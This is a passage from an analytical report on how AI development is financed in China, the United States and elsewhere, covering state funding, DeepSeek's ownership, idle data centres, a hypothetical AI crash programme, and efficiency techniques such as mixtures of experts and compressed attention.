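At Horinger's cost, the plan's $295 billion would buy about 3.7 million H100-equivalents, more than four times what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. Unless Huawei increased its output, the network would take most of the company's chips for years. The $295 billion should not be added to Rhodium's figures, because the state-owned telecom operators are likely to build part of the network and Rhodium already counts their capital expenditure.

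The Chinese government's ability to spend more is limited. *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy* (Boullenois, Black and Caruso, 2026) reports that the government faces slower growth and growing pressure on its budget while it supports more industries than before. It has responded by merging guidance funds, cutting wasteful local subsidies and steering bank loans more closely. One tool for steering loans is relending, in which the central bank lends cheaply to banks that then lend to favoured industries.

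### Whether money or chips limit China more

*China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quotes Logan Wright, who co-wrote Rhodium's study, as predicting that financing constraints "will be probably more decisive" than chips in limiting Chinese AI in the long run. The study gives several reasons. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had 170 billion yuan of free cash flow (cash left over after investment) in 2025, but in the first half of 2026 they spent 16 billion yuan more than they took in. They also earn much of their money from online shopping and advertising, which suffer when Chinese households spend less.

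Chinese AI also earns little. Rhodium puts the annual revenue of all Chinese models at about $10.7 billion, less than 8 percent of the $139 billion that companies are spending on infrastructure. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about $105 billion a year, which is still only 13 percent of American data centre investment. But their revenue is about ten times the Chinese total, which makes it easier to persuade investors to wait for profits.

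Independent Chinese laboratories have few assets to borrow against, so they depend on investors and the stock market. China's STAR 50 index of technology shares fell 43 percent between late July and 20 November 2026. Political Wire's *China’s AI Ambitions Are Running Into a Money Problem* (2026), which quotes The New York Times, contrasts the Chinese companies' search for money with Anthropic's stock market listing, which raised more than $80 billion. That is about three times what the four Chinese laboratories raised in the first eight months of the year. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models", although in 2024 he said the problem was chips, not money.

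Yu argues in *The AI Race Beyond Chips* that access to chips only allows a company to build, and that whether it does depends on financing.

Leia Wang, by contrast, argues that a lack of funding is not holding China back and that Chinese AI companies are more likely to run short of customers, so she expects American limits on investment in China to have little effect. BOFIT, like many others, attributes China's shortage of compute to export controls on chips and chipmaking tools.

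Rhodium's own evidence also suggests that chip shortages limited spending before a lack of money did. Tencent reduced its capital expenditure in 2025 because it had trouble getting AI chips, not because it lacked cash. When more Chinese chips and some Nvidia H200s became available in 2026, spending rose sharply. Large Chinese companies can also still borrow cheaply. Tencent's long-term yuan loans had a median interest rate of 2.8 percent in 2025, while the five largest American cloud companies paid about 4.4 percent on their long-term bonds. Chinese interest rates are generally lower, so state support doesn't explain all of that difference. In September 2026 ByteDance reportedly borrowed $29.6 billion from about 30 banks outside mainland China.

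The two limits also affect each other, because scarce chips cost more and a budget buys fewer of them. For the largest Chinese companies, chips were clearly the tighter limit in 2025. Finance became more important in 2026 as spending overtook cash flow, and it already matters most for independent laboratories. If the American rule of November 2026 on renting chips overseas works, large Chinese companies may again have more money than they can spend on chips. Tencent and Alibaba have warned that the rule will slow their growth in AI.

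American companies also have financial limits. Free cash flow at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle fell from $191 billion in 2025 to $14 billion in the first half of 2026, and the five raised a net $163 billion from debt in those six months. Huxiu reports that investors offered almost five dollars for every dollar of bonds that large technology companies sold in February, but less than two in July.

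### State support in the United States

Stargate is the clearest example of private money with state support. OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX launched it to build data centres across the United States, and said they would invest between $100 billion and $500 billion by 2029. The US government did not contribute any of the announced money, but the Abu Dhabi government took part through MGX, which it backs.

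The federal government also helps such projects in ways that hardly appear in its budget. A January 2025 executive order directed agencies to lease public land for AI data centres and to speed up permits and connections to the power grid. The Trump administration replaced that order in July 2025 but kept the offer of federal land. The value of the offer depends on how much time it saves, and standard counts of AI investment leave it out.

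Direct federal spending on AI, at $5.9 billion of grants and purchases in 2024, is less than 1 percent of what American companies are investing in data centres in 2026. Larger sums go to the industries that supply AI. Congress provided $52.7 billion for semiconductors in the CHIPS Act of 2022, which also supplied most of the money for the Intel shares. In November 2025 the Department of Energy lent $1 billion to the power company Constellation to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Microsoft has agreed to buy the reactor's electricity to match the consumption of its data centres.

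The main federal programme for AI in science is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order required the Department of Energy to connect its laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data, AI models and automated experiments in a single platform. The department had 270 days to demonstrate the platform on at least one scientific problem. It aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

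The Genesis Mission supports research in fields such as energy, materials and physics, and is not a government attempt to build a rival to GPT-6 Astra. The executive order provided no money, so the programme depends on what Congress approves. In December 2025, the department announced a first group of investments worth a little over $320 million, which Anthropic spends on compute in about three days.

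### Who owns DeepSeek

It can be hard to decide whether a laboratory is state-backed, as in the case of DeepSeek. Its first money came from High-Flyer, Liang Wenfeng's investment fund. High-Flyer is a private company, and its profits from trading Chinese shares left DeepSeek unusually free to do research without selling much.

DeepSeek first took money from outside investors in June 2026. It raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) at a valuation above $50 billion, according to *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* (Li, 2026). The largest outside backers were Tencent and the battery maker CATL. *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang, put in a controlling share himself. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) adds that he repeatedly told investors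 he was still pursuing artificial general intelligence.

DeepSeek's second funding round, in October, raised nearly $16 billion. Tencent and CATL invested again, as China Daily's *DeepSeek nears $15 billion funding round backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) reported shortly before the round closed. The other investors included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. DeepSeek may have received state money earlier, since Chen named it in July as one of several technology companies with the Chinese state as an investor.

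The two rounds raised about $23 billion, almost twice the private investment in all Chinese AI companies in 2025. Even so, the October money would cover only about five months of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at its recent rate.

DeepSeek has been state-backed since October, in that state institutions own part of it and have given it money, but this does not mean the state controls it. If state investors had supplied the whole $16 billion October round at a pre-money valuation of $50 billion, they would own about 24 percent of the company (16 ÷ 66) from that round. Their real share is almost certainly smaller, because Tencent, CATL and others also invested. However, even without owning shares, Beijing can put pressure on a private company through regulation and access to chips.

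Both rounds came after DeepSeek had released V4 Pro and the earlier models that made the company famous, so those models are poor evidence for the value of state investment in laboratories.

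## Whether state money speeds up frontier AI

Public money has probably done little so far to speed up frontier AI. Much of it goes to firms far from the frontier or to computers that are partly idle. The evidence is indirect, because the best studies count patents, software products and investment deals, and none measures how much sooner a frontier model arrived.

### What the money has to achieve

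State money speeds up frontier AI if extra public money lets developers reach a given level of capability earlier than they otherwise would have. Researchers can only estimate the time saved because they can't observe when developers would have reached that level without the extra money.

For compute the estimate is fairly simple. If public money raises a developer's compute by a fraction s, and that compute would have grown k-fold a year anyway, the time gained is:

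t = ln(1 + s) ÷ ln k

With k at 4.5, 10 percent more compute is worth about 23 days, and twice as much is worth five and a half months. The size of s depends on more than the budget:

s = a × u × f × M ÷ (p × C)

M is the public money, p is the price of an H100-equivalent, and C is the compute that capable developers already have. Programmes tend to fail on the other three terms. The term a is the ratio of additional spending to public money. It is zero if companies would have bought the same chips anyway, and above one if state money attracts private money. The term u is the share of the new chips in use, and f is the share that reaches developers able to train a frontier model.

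China's National AI Industry Investment Fund has $8.2 billion. It invests in companies rather than simply buying chips, but if it spent everything on compute at the same unit cost as Huawei's Horinger site, it could buy about 104,000 H100-equivalents, or 17 percent of what the top five Chinese developers had at the end of 2025. Those developers would gain 39 days if they received and used all of this compute and it was all additional, meaning they would not otherwise have had it. They would gain six days if half were additional and 30 percent were in use.

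State money can speed up AI developers only if there are chips available to buy. If the developers it funds are behind the frontier, it narrows the gap without advancing the frontier.

Another weakness of compute subsidies is that the supplier may keep part of the benefit. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) cites subsidies from two Chinese city governments. Beijing spends 100 million yuan a year, and Shenzhen spends 500 million and covers up to half of a firm's compute costs. Together that is about $84 million, less than Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in a day. The paper models a supplier that charges other firms to adapt its AI model. It finds that a subsidy can be worth more to consumers than it costs when compute and related costs are low enough. When compute is expensive, as it normally is at the frontier, the supplier still faces high costs and keeps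 its prices high.

### What studies of state venture capital found

*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest study of Chinese state investment in AI. It traces the money of 1,863 government funds through up to four layers of intermediate funds and links more than 90 percent of it to operating companies. The total was $912 billion, including $184 billion for AI that went to 9,623 firms.

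The government funds chose weaker firms than private investors did. At the time of investment, privately backed firms had produced three times as much AI software as government-backed firms. By the end of 2023, the government-backed firms had increased their output by around 500 percent. The privately backed firms grew more slowly but still produced more in total. A firm that starts small can have a higher growth rate while adding fewer products. Going from one product to six is growth of 500 percent, while going from three to nine is growth of 200 percent but adds one more product.

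The study also offers evidence on whether state money adds to private investment. Of the AI firms that received both government and private investment, 71 percent got government money first. Private investors were much more likely to follow when a government fund had invested in the firm directly than when it had invested through another fund, and the difference was largest for firms that had produced little software. Beraja and colleagues infer that private investors value the government's choice of firm more than its money. Only about a fifth of the government's AI investments were direct, so private investors got the weaker signal from most of the money.

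None of this proves that the government's money caused the growth, since its funds may be good at spotting firms that were about to grow. The definition of an AI firm is also so broad that it includes any company whose registered business mentions terms such as "big data" or "automation". Some 1.4 million Chinese firms meet this definition, and perhaps a few dozen of them train large models.

Cheng, Xu and Yang (2026), in *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China*, come closer to a causal estimate. A 2014 reform of China's Budget Law made it harder for cities to hand out subsidies, so many turned to venture capital instead. The reform hit hardest where subsidies had been largest. Cheng and colleagues therefore compared cities by their earlier subsidies, using a model of this form:

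expected deals = exp(city effect + year effect + β × ln(earlier subsidy) × after reform)

The estimate of β is 0.38 for government deals and 0.35 for private ones, so a city that had subsidised its firms twice as heavily as another had about 30 percent more government deals and 27 percent more private deals after the reform. Fewer new firms appeared in cities that had subsidised more heavily, but those firms had more capital, and the cities' patents received more citations.

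This is decent but not conclusive evidence that government venture capital attracts private money, because the reform also cut subsidies and private investors may have been responding to that. The study measures the number of deals, not their value, and covers every industry. Government funds in it favoured manufacturing and older, larger companies, a cautious approach that is unlikely to produce another company like DeepSeek.

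*Innovation Policies and Inventors' Productivity*, by Liu, Moshirian and colleagues, compares AI inventors in countries that had adopted a national AI policy with those in countries that had not yet adopted one, covering 42 countries and policies up to 2019. After a policy began, the share of inventors' patents that were novel (unlike any others filed that year) rose by 2.8 percentage points. But the number of patents fell by about 9 percent relative to the comparison group, and average citations fell by 30 percent. Output recovered after about three years.

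Liu and colleagues read this as a normal result of riskier research, which fits the rise in novelty. But three years is a long time in AI, and patents are a poor guide to frontier models because their makers keep their best methods secret. In the study, Saudi Arabia's policies had the largest average annual public budget, at about $6 billion, followed by Britain's at $4.2 billion. China and the United States, which went on to lead, had smaller budgets of $2.6 billion and $1.7 billion.

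Research funding shows a similar pattern to venture capital. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 6,517 papers on large general-purpose models and surveyed 229 of their first authors. More compute was correlated with more national funding and more citations, but the cause is again uncertain because strong research groups tend to attract all three.

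Chinese state money may also be meant for something other than frontier AI. Caixin Global's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) argues that the government favours industrial automation over the most advanced research, partly because it is worried about jobs. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on AI sovereignty, suggests that China's coordination of investment and deployment may help AI move from the laboratory to the factory sooner. If so, a study of frontier models would miss most of what Beijing is funding.

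### Idle chips in public data centres

China had more than 500 AI computing centres in use by June 2026 and almost 400 more planned or under construction, according to Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026). A state research institute found that customers used 1.4 billion of the about 3.8 billion chip-hours that Chinese AI centres offered in 2025, or 37 percent. The server maker Inspur puts average use at about 30 percent.

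A total of 3.8 billion chip-hours is the output of about 434,000 chips running for all 8,760 hours of a year. China had the equivalent of nearly 2 million H100s at the end of 2025, and the actual number of chips was higher because its average chip is slower than an H100. The institute's figure therefore seems to leave out most of the country's AI chips, probably including many that the large technology companies keep for their own use. Alibaba's chief executive says hardly any of the chips in its cloud are idle.

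The claim that 80 percent of Chinese data centres may stand idle circulated in the summer of 2026 after JPMorgan quoted it. Huxiu's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026) objects that the figure mixes ordinary data centres with AI centres. "Utilisation" also has at least five meanings in the industry, from the share of racks with equipment in them to the share of computing time that earns money, and the results differ widely. In one western Chinese city, an AI centre with about a thousand chips had filled less than half of its racks, and the installed servers were less than 30 percent used. On those figures, less than 15 percent of the planned capacity was in use.

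The empty centres result from how China rewards local officials. Officials have targets for investment, the number of racks and total computing power, whereas AI companies care about the cost of an hour's computing. In their latest five-year plans, 119 Chinese cities name AI as a priority. One county in Shandong planned a centre costing 1.5 billion yuan.

Many centres are also too far from their users. The "East Data, West Compute" programme encouraged building in western provinces, where power is cheap and the climate is cool. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* explains that running models for users (inference) requires quick responses, and most users live in the east. Some western centres use only 20 to 30 percent of their capacity, while the government's target is at least 60 percent. AIwire (2025) reports that builders expected demand for training just as demand was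 moving to inference.

Liang (2026) writes in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* that advanced chips are scarce while lower-grade capacity sits idle because of incompatible software and poor scheduling. Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* covers a November conference in Shanghai where one speaker noted that training needs large clusters and inference needs small units. A Tencent manager said that demand was growing three times as fast as supply.

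China's surplus of computing capacity does little to ease the shortage for frontier developers, because a thousand chips in a county town cannot join a training run that needs tens of thousands on one fast network. Beijing has discouraged new centres in cities where existing ones are less than half used. In 2025 the industry ministry also planned a network to pool and sell spare capacity, according to TechRadar's *Like with EV, China could flood its market*. Pooling could help with inference and small experiments, and it would help frontier training if Chinese laboratories could then move their own better chips to that work.

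State money has worked better on buildings and power. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) estimates that China has more than 24 gigawatts of data centres, a third of them owned by state telecom operators, and routinely completes a 100-megawatt facility in under 12 months. The state grid companies plan to invest more than $746 billion between 2026 and 2030. ByteDance rents about a fifth of the country's data centre capacity and owns almost none, so it can expand without building. But Chinese developers are short of chips rather than power.

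### A national crash programme

In November 2024, the top recommendation of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence. That June, the essay series *Situational Awareness* had predicted that Washington would start such a project around 2026 or 2027. Its chapter *IV. The Project* describes a scenario in which fear of a Chinese effort leads the national security agencies to get involved.

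In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated what such a project could train. They assumed the government would start it, pool the private sector's chips and spend as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of GDP at its peak, equivalent to about $122 billion a year today. NASA cost 0.8 percent during the Apollo programme, equivalent to $244 billion.

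Their calculation takes the Apollo figure for three years, keeps 80 percent of it for hardware, and lets the speed that a dollar buys improve by 30 percent a year. A dollar spent on H100s bought 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and 8-bit arithmetic doubles that. The training run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds, at 40 percent of peak speed:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

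As a check, Berg and Ho projected Nvidia's American sales at about 27 million H100-equivalents, which they calculated was enough for 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. I get closer to 1.8 × 10²⁹, assuming the chips run at 40 percent of peak speed. Their final estimate was 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, 500 times the largest training run when they made the estimate. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, an earlier Epoch AI report, examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year and reach that scale by 2030. Compared with that timeline, the project would gain about two years.

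Berg and Ho thought the project's power needs were manageable. They estimated that it would need 7.4 gigawatts, less than the 8.8 gigawatts of gas plants already planned for 2027, and noted that the president could use the Defense Production Act to give it priority. This now seems optimistic. At Colossus 2's ratio of compute to power, 27 million H100-equivalents would need about 23 gigawatts, roughly what Epoch AI expects all American AI data centres to need by late 2027. Newer chips would need less power, but probably not as little as a third of that.

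Private companies have since outspent the hypothetical crash programme. The biggest American technology companies are expected to spend $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, 2.7 times the Apollo figure. The United States will have received about 32 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, a year ahead of the programme, if it got 72 percent of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025 and gets 78 percent of Nvidia's expected output in 2026.

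The largest known training run, GPT-6 Astra, used 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about a two-hundredth of the size that Berg and Ho projected. Companies divide AI chips among rival laboratories, and each laboratory divides its share among experiments, training and paying customers. A national project would therefore have to take chips from these uses, since spending more would add little.

Berg and Ho thought that pooling compute alone could bring progress forward by about a year, and newer figures give a similar result. The United States had perhaps 9 to 12 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, five to seven times what OpenAI used. By the formula above, a single developer with all of them would be 13 to 15 months ahead of OpenAI in compute. Pooling them would mean shutting down most commercial AI services and losing the revenue that pays for the next chips.

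The full gain might not appear for other reasons. Developers test new methods at intermediate sizes before they risk a very large run, and more funding would not eliminate the time those tests take. A war over Taiwan might prompt a crash programme, but it would also cut off the supply of chips. Such a project is also not certain to happen, as *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argues. The Genesis Mission, the nearest American equivalent so far, does not pool companies' chips.

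### Programmes in other countries

Other governments have tried to buy a place in AI with much smaller sums. Their announced plans differ greatly in scale:

| Programme | Money | Chips | Share of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories (planned) | €20 billion | up to 500,000 | 72% |
| South Korean government purchases (planned) | not separately stated | 50,000 | 7% |
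| IndiaAI Mission | $1.25 billion | 38,000 | 2% |
| Britain's Isambard-AI | £225 million | 5,448 | 0.3% |

The first two shares assume chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, at 2.5 H100-equivalents each.

The European Commission announced its €20 billion plan for AI gigafactories in February 2025, and later set their number at up to five, with about 100,000 advanced chips in each. At American prices, five sites with their chips, buildings and power would cost about $46 billion, so €20 billion would pay for roughly half. Even all five would give Europe less compute than OpenAI had before any of them opened. Europe would also have to decide who uses the compute. Splitting it among hundreds of universities and start-ups would support a great deal of research but no frontier training run.

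In August 2025 the South Korean government chose five teams to build national models with state support, with a target of 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models. LG's entry, K-EXAONE, came first when judges narrowed the field in January 2026. LG reported that it scored slightly higher than OpenAI's open-weight model from five months earlier, which was well below OpenAI's best. The judges dropped Naver, the country's largest internet company, after it reused part of Alibaba's Qwen. A rule against such reuse makes sense if the aim is independence, but it rules out one of the quickest ways to catch up.

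The planned 50,000 chips would give the Korean government about 125,000 H100-equivalents, as much compute as China's top five developers had on average at the end of 2025. If Korean models remain far behind Chinese ones with that much compute, the reason is probably that Korean teams lack experience or that several of them have to share the chips.

India offers a similar test. In 2025 its government promised the start-up Sarvam 4,096 H100s for six months. At a quarter of their peak speed, those chips could do about 3.2 × 10²⁵ operations in that time, nearly eight times what Moonshot used for the final training of Kimi K2 Thinking. Including experiments, a Chinese laboratory might use close to that much computation to develop one leading model. Sarvam's largest model, announced in February 2026, is mainly for handling Indian languages well. It has 105 billion parameters, compared with 2.8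 trillion for Kimi K3.

The United Arab Emirates came nearest to the frontier with a state laboratory. In September 2023, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B, then one of the largest open-weight models, trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, which counts six FLOP per parameter per token, its training took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 18 percent of what OpenAI used for GPT-4, released six months earlier. Falcon 180B did not match GPT-4, and the institute has not since released a model that large relative to the frontier. The country's largest project is now Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt site. The Emirati company G42 is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. Its first 200 megawatts could hold about 236,000 H100-equivalents, largely under the control of American companies.

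Britain has gone the furthest towards buying compute for researchers instead of funding a national model. Isambard-AI, which opened in Bristol in 2025, is one of Europe's most powerful public AI machines, but it has about a three-hundredth of OpenAI's compute. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its American parent supplies its chips and money.

### Access or a new frontier developer

In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue that most states should spend their money on secure access. In June 2026 the US government told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Governments and companies in allied countries lost access without warning.

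Woodward and Rogoyski recommend agreements that guarantee access, domestic data centres for running models, open-weight models as a fallback, and regional pooling of compute. A country can have all of these without training a frontier model. Open-weight models have improved with each Chinese release, but relying on them as a fallback depends on Chinese developers continuing to publish. A public data centre is worth having as insurance against losing access, even if it never shortens the lag.

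*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026) claims that several small, specialised models can serve institutions better than one frontier model. Its proof assumes that trust in a model falls as the model grows beyond a certain size. That may be true of some regulators, but the paper does not measure it, so the result is a weak reason for a government to stop caring about the frontier.

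The case for a state creating a new developer is stronger than the record of public programmes suggests. The average top-five Chinese developer had about 120,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which would cost about $4.4 billion at American prices. Britain, Saudi Arabia or the EU could afford that. If a Chinese laboratory can stay within a year of the frontier on that budget, a state could in principle fund another to do the same. It would need to give most of the chips to one team, choose that team well and leave it alone, all of which are hard for officials who must answer to many applicants.

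A state-created developer would find it harder to stay at the frontier than to reach it. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. To keep pace, a $4.4 billion programme would have to grow to between $18 billion and $54 billion within two years. Few parliaments would vote for that, so the developer would soon need private investors. The Chinese studies give some reason to think private investors would contribute, at least where the government had picked a firm they could have confidence in.

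## How developers with less compute cut its cost

Developers with few chips cut the cost of a model mainly by doing less arithmetic for each token and by reducing the time that slow chips sit idle. In 2024, DeepSeek trained its V3 model with less than a tenth of the arithmetic that Meta had used for a comparable model. Most of these methods are public and American developers use them too, so the methods explain the low cost of training Chinese models better than they explain why those models are only months behind American ones.

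### Mixtures of experts

A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. Attention gathers information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms the result. In an ordinary ("dense") model, every token passes through every parameter. A mixture of experts replaces the feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts, and handles each token in three steps:

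1. A small network, the router, gives every expert a score.
2. The few experts with the highest scores process the token, while the others do nothing.
3. The layer combines their outputs and adds the output of one or two shared experts, which process every token.

The parameters that a token passes through are its active parameters. Training compute depends on these, so N in the 6ND rule is the number of active parameters, not the total. Moonshot's technical reports, *Kimi K2* (2025) and *Kimi K3* (2026), and DeepSeek's, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), give these sizes:

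| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share | Training tokens | Compute (6ND) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
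| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | not disclosed | unknown |

The method saves arithmetic but not memory, because every expert must stay in memory in case a token needs it. *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, calculates that Kimi K3's parameters take up 5.56 terabytes at 16 bits each. Storing them alone takes about 70 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and training takes far more.

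The experts sit on different chips, so the other chips have to wait for the busiest one. Routers make this imbalance worse, because an expert that receives many tokens gets more training and is then chosen even more often. DeepSeek-V3 corrected the imbalance by lowering an overloaded expert's score by a fixed amount after each training step. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, by codepointer, explains why this method no longer worked for Kimi K3, which has 896 experts in almost every layer and uses 16 of them per token. With so many experts, fixed corrections either overshoot or take too long, so Moonshot calculates the right correction directly from the scores of a whole batch of tokens.

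### Compressed, linear and sparse attention

Attention takes more compute per token as a text gets longer. For each token, the model calculates a query (a description of the information relevant to it), a key (a description of the information it contains) and a value (the information it passes on). The model compares the new token's query with every earlier key and adds up the values, giving more weight to better matches. It therefore has to keep all the earlier keys and values in memory, in what engineers call the key-value cache.

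An ordinary cache for Kimi K3 would take up 4.6 terabytes for a million tokens. Each of the model's 93 layers has 96 attention heads, and each head has a key and a value of 128 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, that makes 96 × 2 × 128 × 2 = 49,152 bytes per token in each layer.

In 2024, DeepSeek introduced a way to compress the cache in its V2 model. In each layer, the model stores one short list of numbers per token instead of separate keys and values for every head, and reconstructs the keys and values from the list when needed. In Kimi K3 the list has 576 numbers, or 1,152 bytes. If all 93 layers worked this way, the cache for a million tokens would shrink to about 107 gigabytes.

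Linear attention goes further and does without a growing cache. Ordinary attention rescales the match scores so that they add up to one, which requires every earlier key. Without that rescaling, the output for token t can be rearranged:

o_t = Σ (q_t · k_i) v_i = q_tᵀ S_t, where S_t = Σ k_i v_iᵀ

Here q, k and v are the query, key and value, and the sums run over all tokens i up to t. S_t is a table with a fixed size of 128 × 128 numbers. The model adds each new token to the table and can then discard the token's key and value.

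After 128 tokens, some keys in the table have to overlap, and the model can no longer retrieve one token's value without mixing in others. Moonshot's version, Kimi Delta Attention, reduces this mixing by fading old contents and by erasing whatever the table holds under a similar key before it writes a new entry. It still cannot recall an exact word from far back, so Kimi K3 uses linear attention in 69 layers and full attention in the other 24. Together the layers need about 28 gigabytes for a million tokens, which fits in the memory of one H100. For texts shorter than about 2,900 tokens, the linear layers use more memory than full attention would in their place.

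DeepSeek V4 uses sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the earlier ones. In about half of V4 Pro's layers, the model merges every four tokens into one entry, so a million tokens become 250,000 entries. A quick scoring step picks the 1,024 most relevant entries, and the model applies full attention only to those. In the remaining layers, it merges every 128 tokens and attends to all the resulting entries, roughly 7,800 for a million tokens. Both kinds of layer also attend to the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, which preserves the detail of nearby text.

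### Fewer bits and busier chips

An 8-bit number takes up half the memory of a 16-bit one, and an H100 can process it twice as fast, but it introduces more rounding error. DeepSeek did most of the multiplications in V3's training in 8 bits and kept the steps most sensitive to rounding at higher precision. DeepSeek V4 stores its experts' parameters in 4 bits, and DeepSeek applied this rounding during post-training so that the model could adapt to it. On current chips, the 4-bit format saves memory but doesn't speed up the arithmetic. If all of V4 Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters were stored in 4 bits, they would take up 0.8 terabytes, compared with 3.2 terabytes in 16 bits.

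Weak links between chips are a particular problem for mixtures of experts, which constantly send tokens from chip to chip. DeepSeek's answer is to split the experts into small groups. While the chips calculate with one group, they send out tokens for the next and return the results of the one before. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, this makes inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast in general, and up to 1.96 times as fast when responses have to be quick. The links cause no delay as long as

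C ÷ B ≤ V_comp ÷ V_comm

C is the chip's speed in operations per second, and B is the speed of its links in bytes per second. V_comp and V_comm are the operations and bytes that each token needs for each expert. For V4 Pro, V_comp/V_comm is 6,144 operations per byte. A chip running at the H800's peak of 1,979 trillion operations a second would therefore need links of about 322 gigabytes a second, and faster links would add little. A developer that writes its software this way loses less from export rules that limit link speed.

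Moonshot had to rewrite its linear attention for the same reason. The simplest program updates the table one token at a time, which leaves the parts of the chip that multiply whole matrices idle. On an H100, those parts do about 990 trillion operations a second, compared with 67 trillion for the rest. Moonshot's program handles 16 tokens together, so a million tokens take 62,500 consecutive steps instead of a million. 吕 (2026) reports in *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计* that Moonshot's program processes prompts 1.72 to 2.22 times as fast as the standard program on Nvidia's H20.

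Writing such software used to require scarce specialists. Moonshot says in its announcement of Kimi K3 that an early version of the model did most of the team's work on these low-level programs.

### The $5.6 million training run

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, made these methods famous. The model has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 6 FLOP per parameter per token. According to DeepSeek's technical report, training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, with 2.664 million for pre-training, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that cost $5.576 million. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, so the run would have taken about 57 days.

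The 2.788 million chip-hours DeepSeek reported are plausible, and it did not need a secret stock of better chips to complete the run in that time. Dividing the run's 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by those hours gives about 330 trillion operations a second per chip, or 17 percent of the H800's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. That is near the low end of the usual range of 15 to 35 percent.

However, $5.6 million is the price of renting the chips for one successful training run. DeepSeek said in its report that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and data costs. If the final run used the same share of research compute as final runs did at OpenAI, MiniMax or Z.ai (9.6 to 22.6 percent), DeepSeek would have spent $25 million to $58 million on compute to develop the model. A data centre for 2,048 such chips would cost about $76 million at American prices. Many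 news reports in January 2025 nevertheless compared the $5.6 million with the entire budgets of American laboratories.

A fairer comparison is with Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model that Meta released in July 2024. Meta reported using 30.8 million H100-hours to train it, 11 times DeepSeek's figure. Llama's training also took about 11 times as many operations, because the two models read similar amounts of text but Llama used 405 billion parameters for each token, while DeepSeek's model used 37 billion. Almost all of the saving therefore came from the mixture of experts rather than from running the chips faster. A comparison with a dense model of the same total size, 671 billion parameters, would overstate the saving at 18-fold, because a mixture of experts is usually weaker than a dense model of that size.

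The dispute resumed on 8 September 2026, when the FBI, the National Security Agency and the American cybersecurity agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and four other companies of extracting "capabilities worth billions" from American models since 2024 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*). The agencies said this had let DeepSeek understate its training cost. China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless".

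The number of chip-hours could be correct even if the agencies are right. Training on another model's outputs (distillation) mainly saves the cost of research and producing data, which the $5.6 million never included. The figure would then be accurate for the training run but a poor guide to the cost of developing such a model without American help.

### What DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 changed

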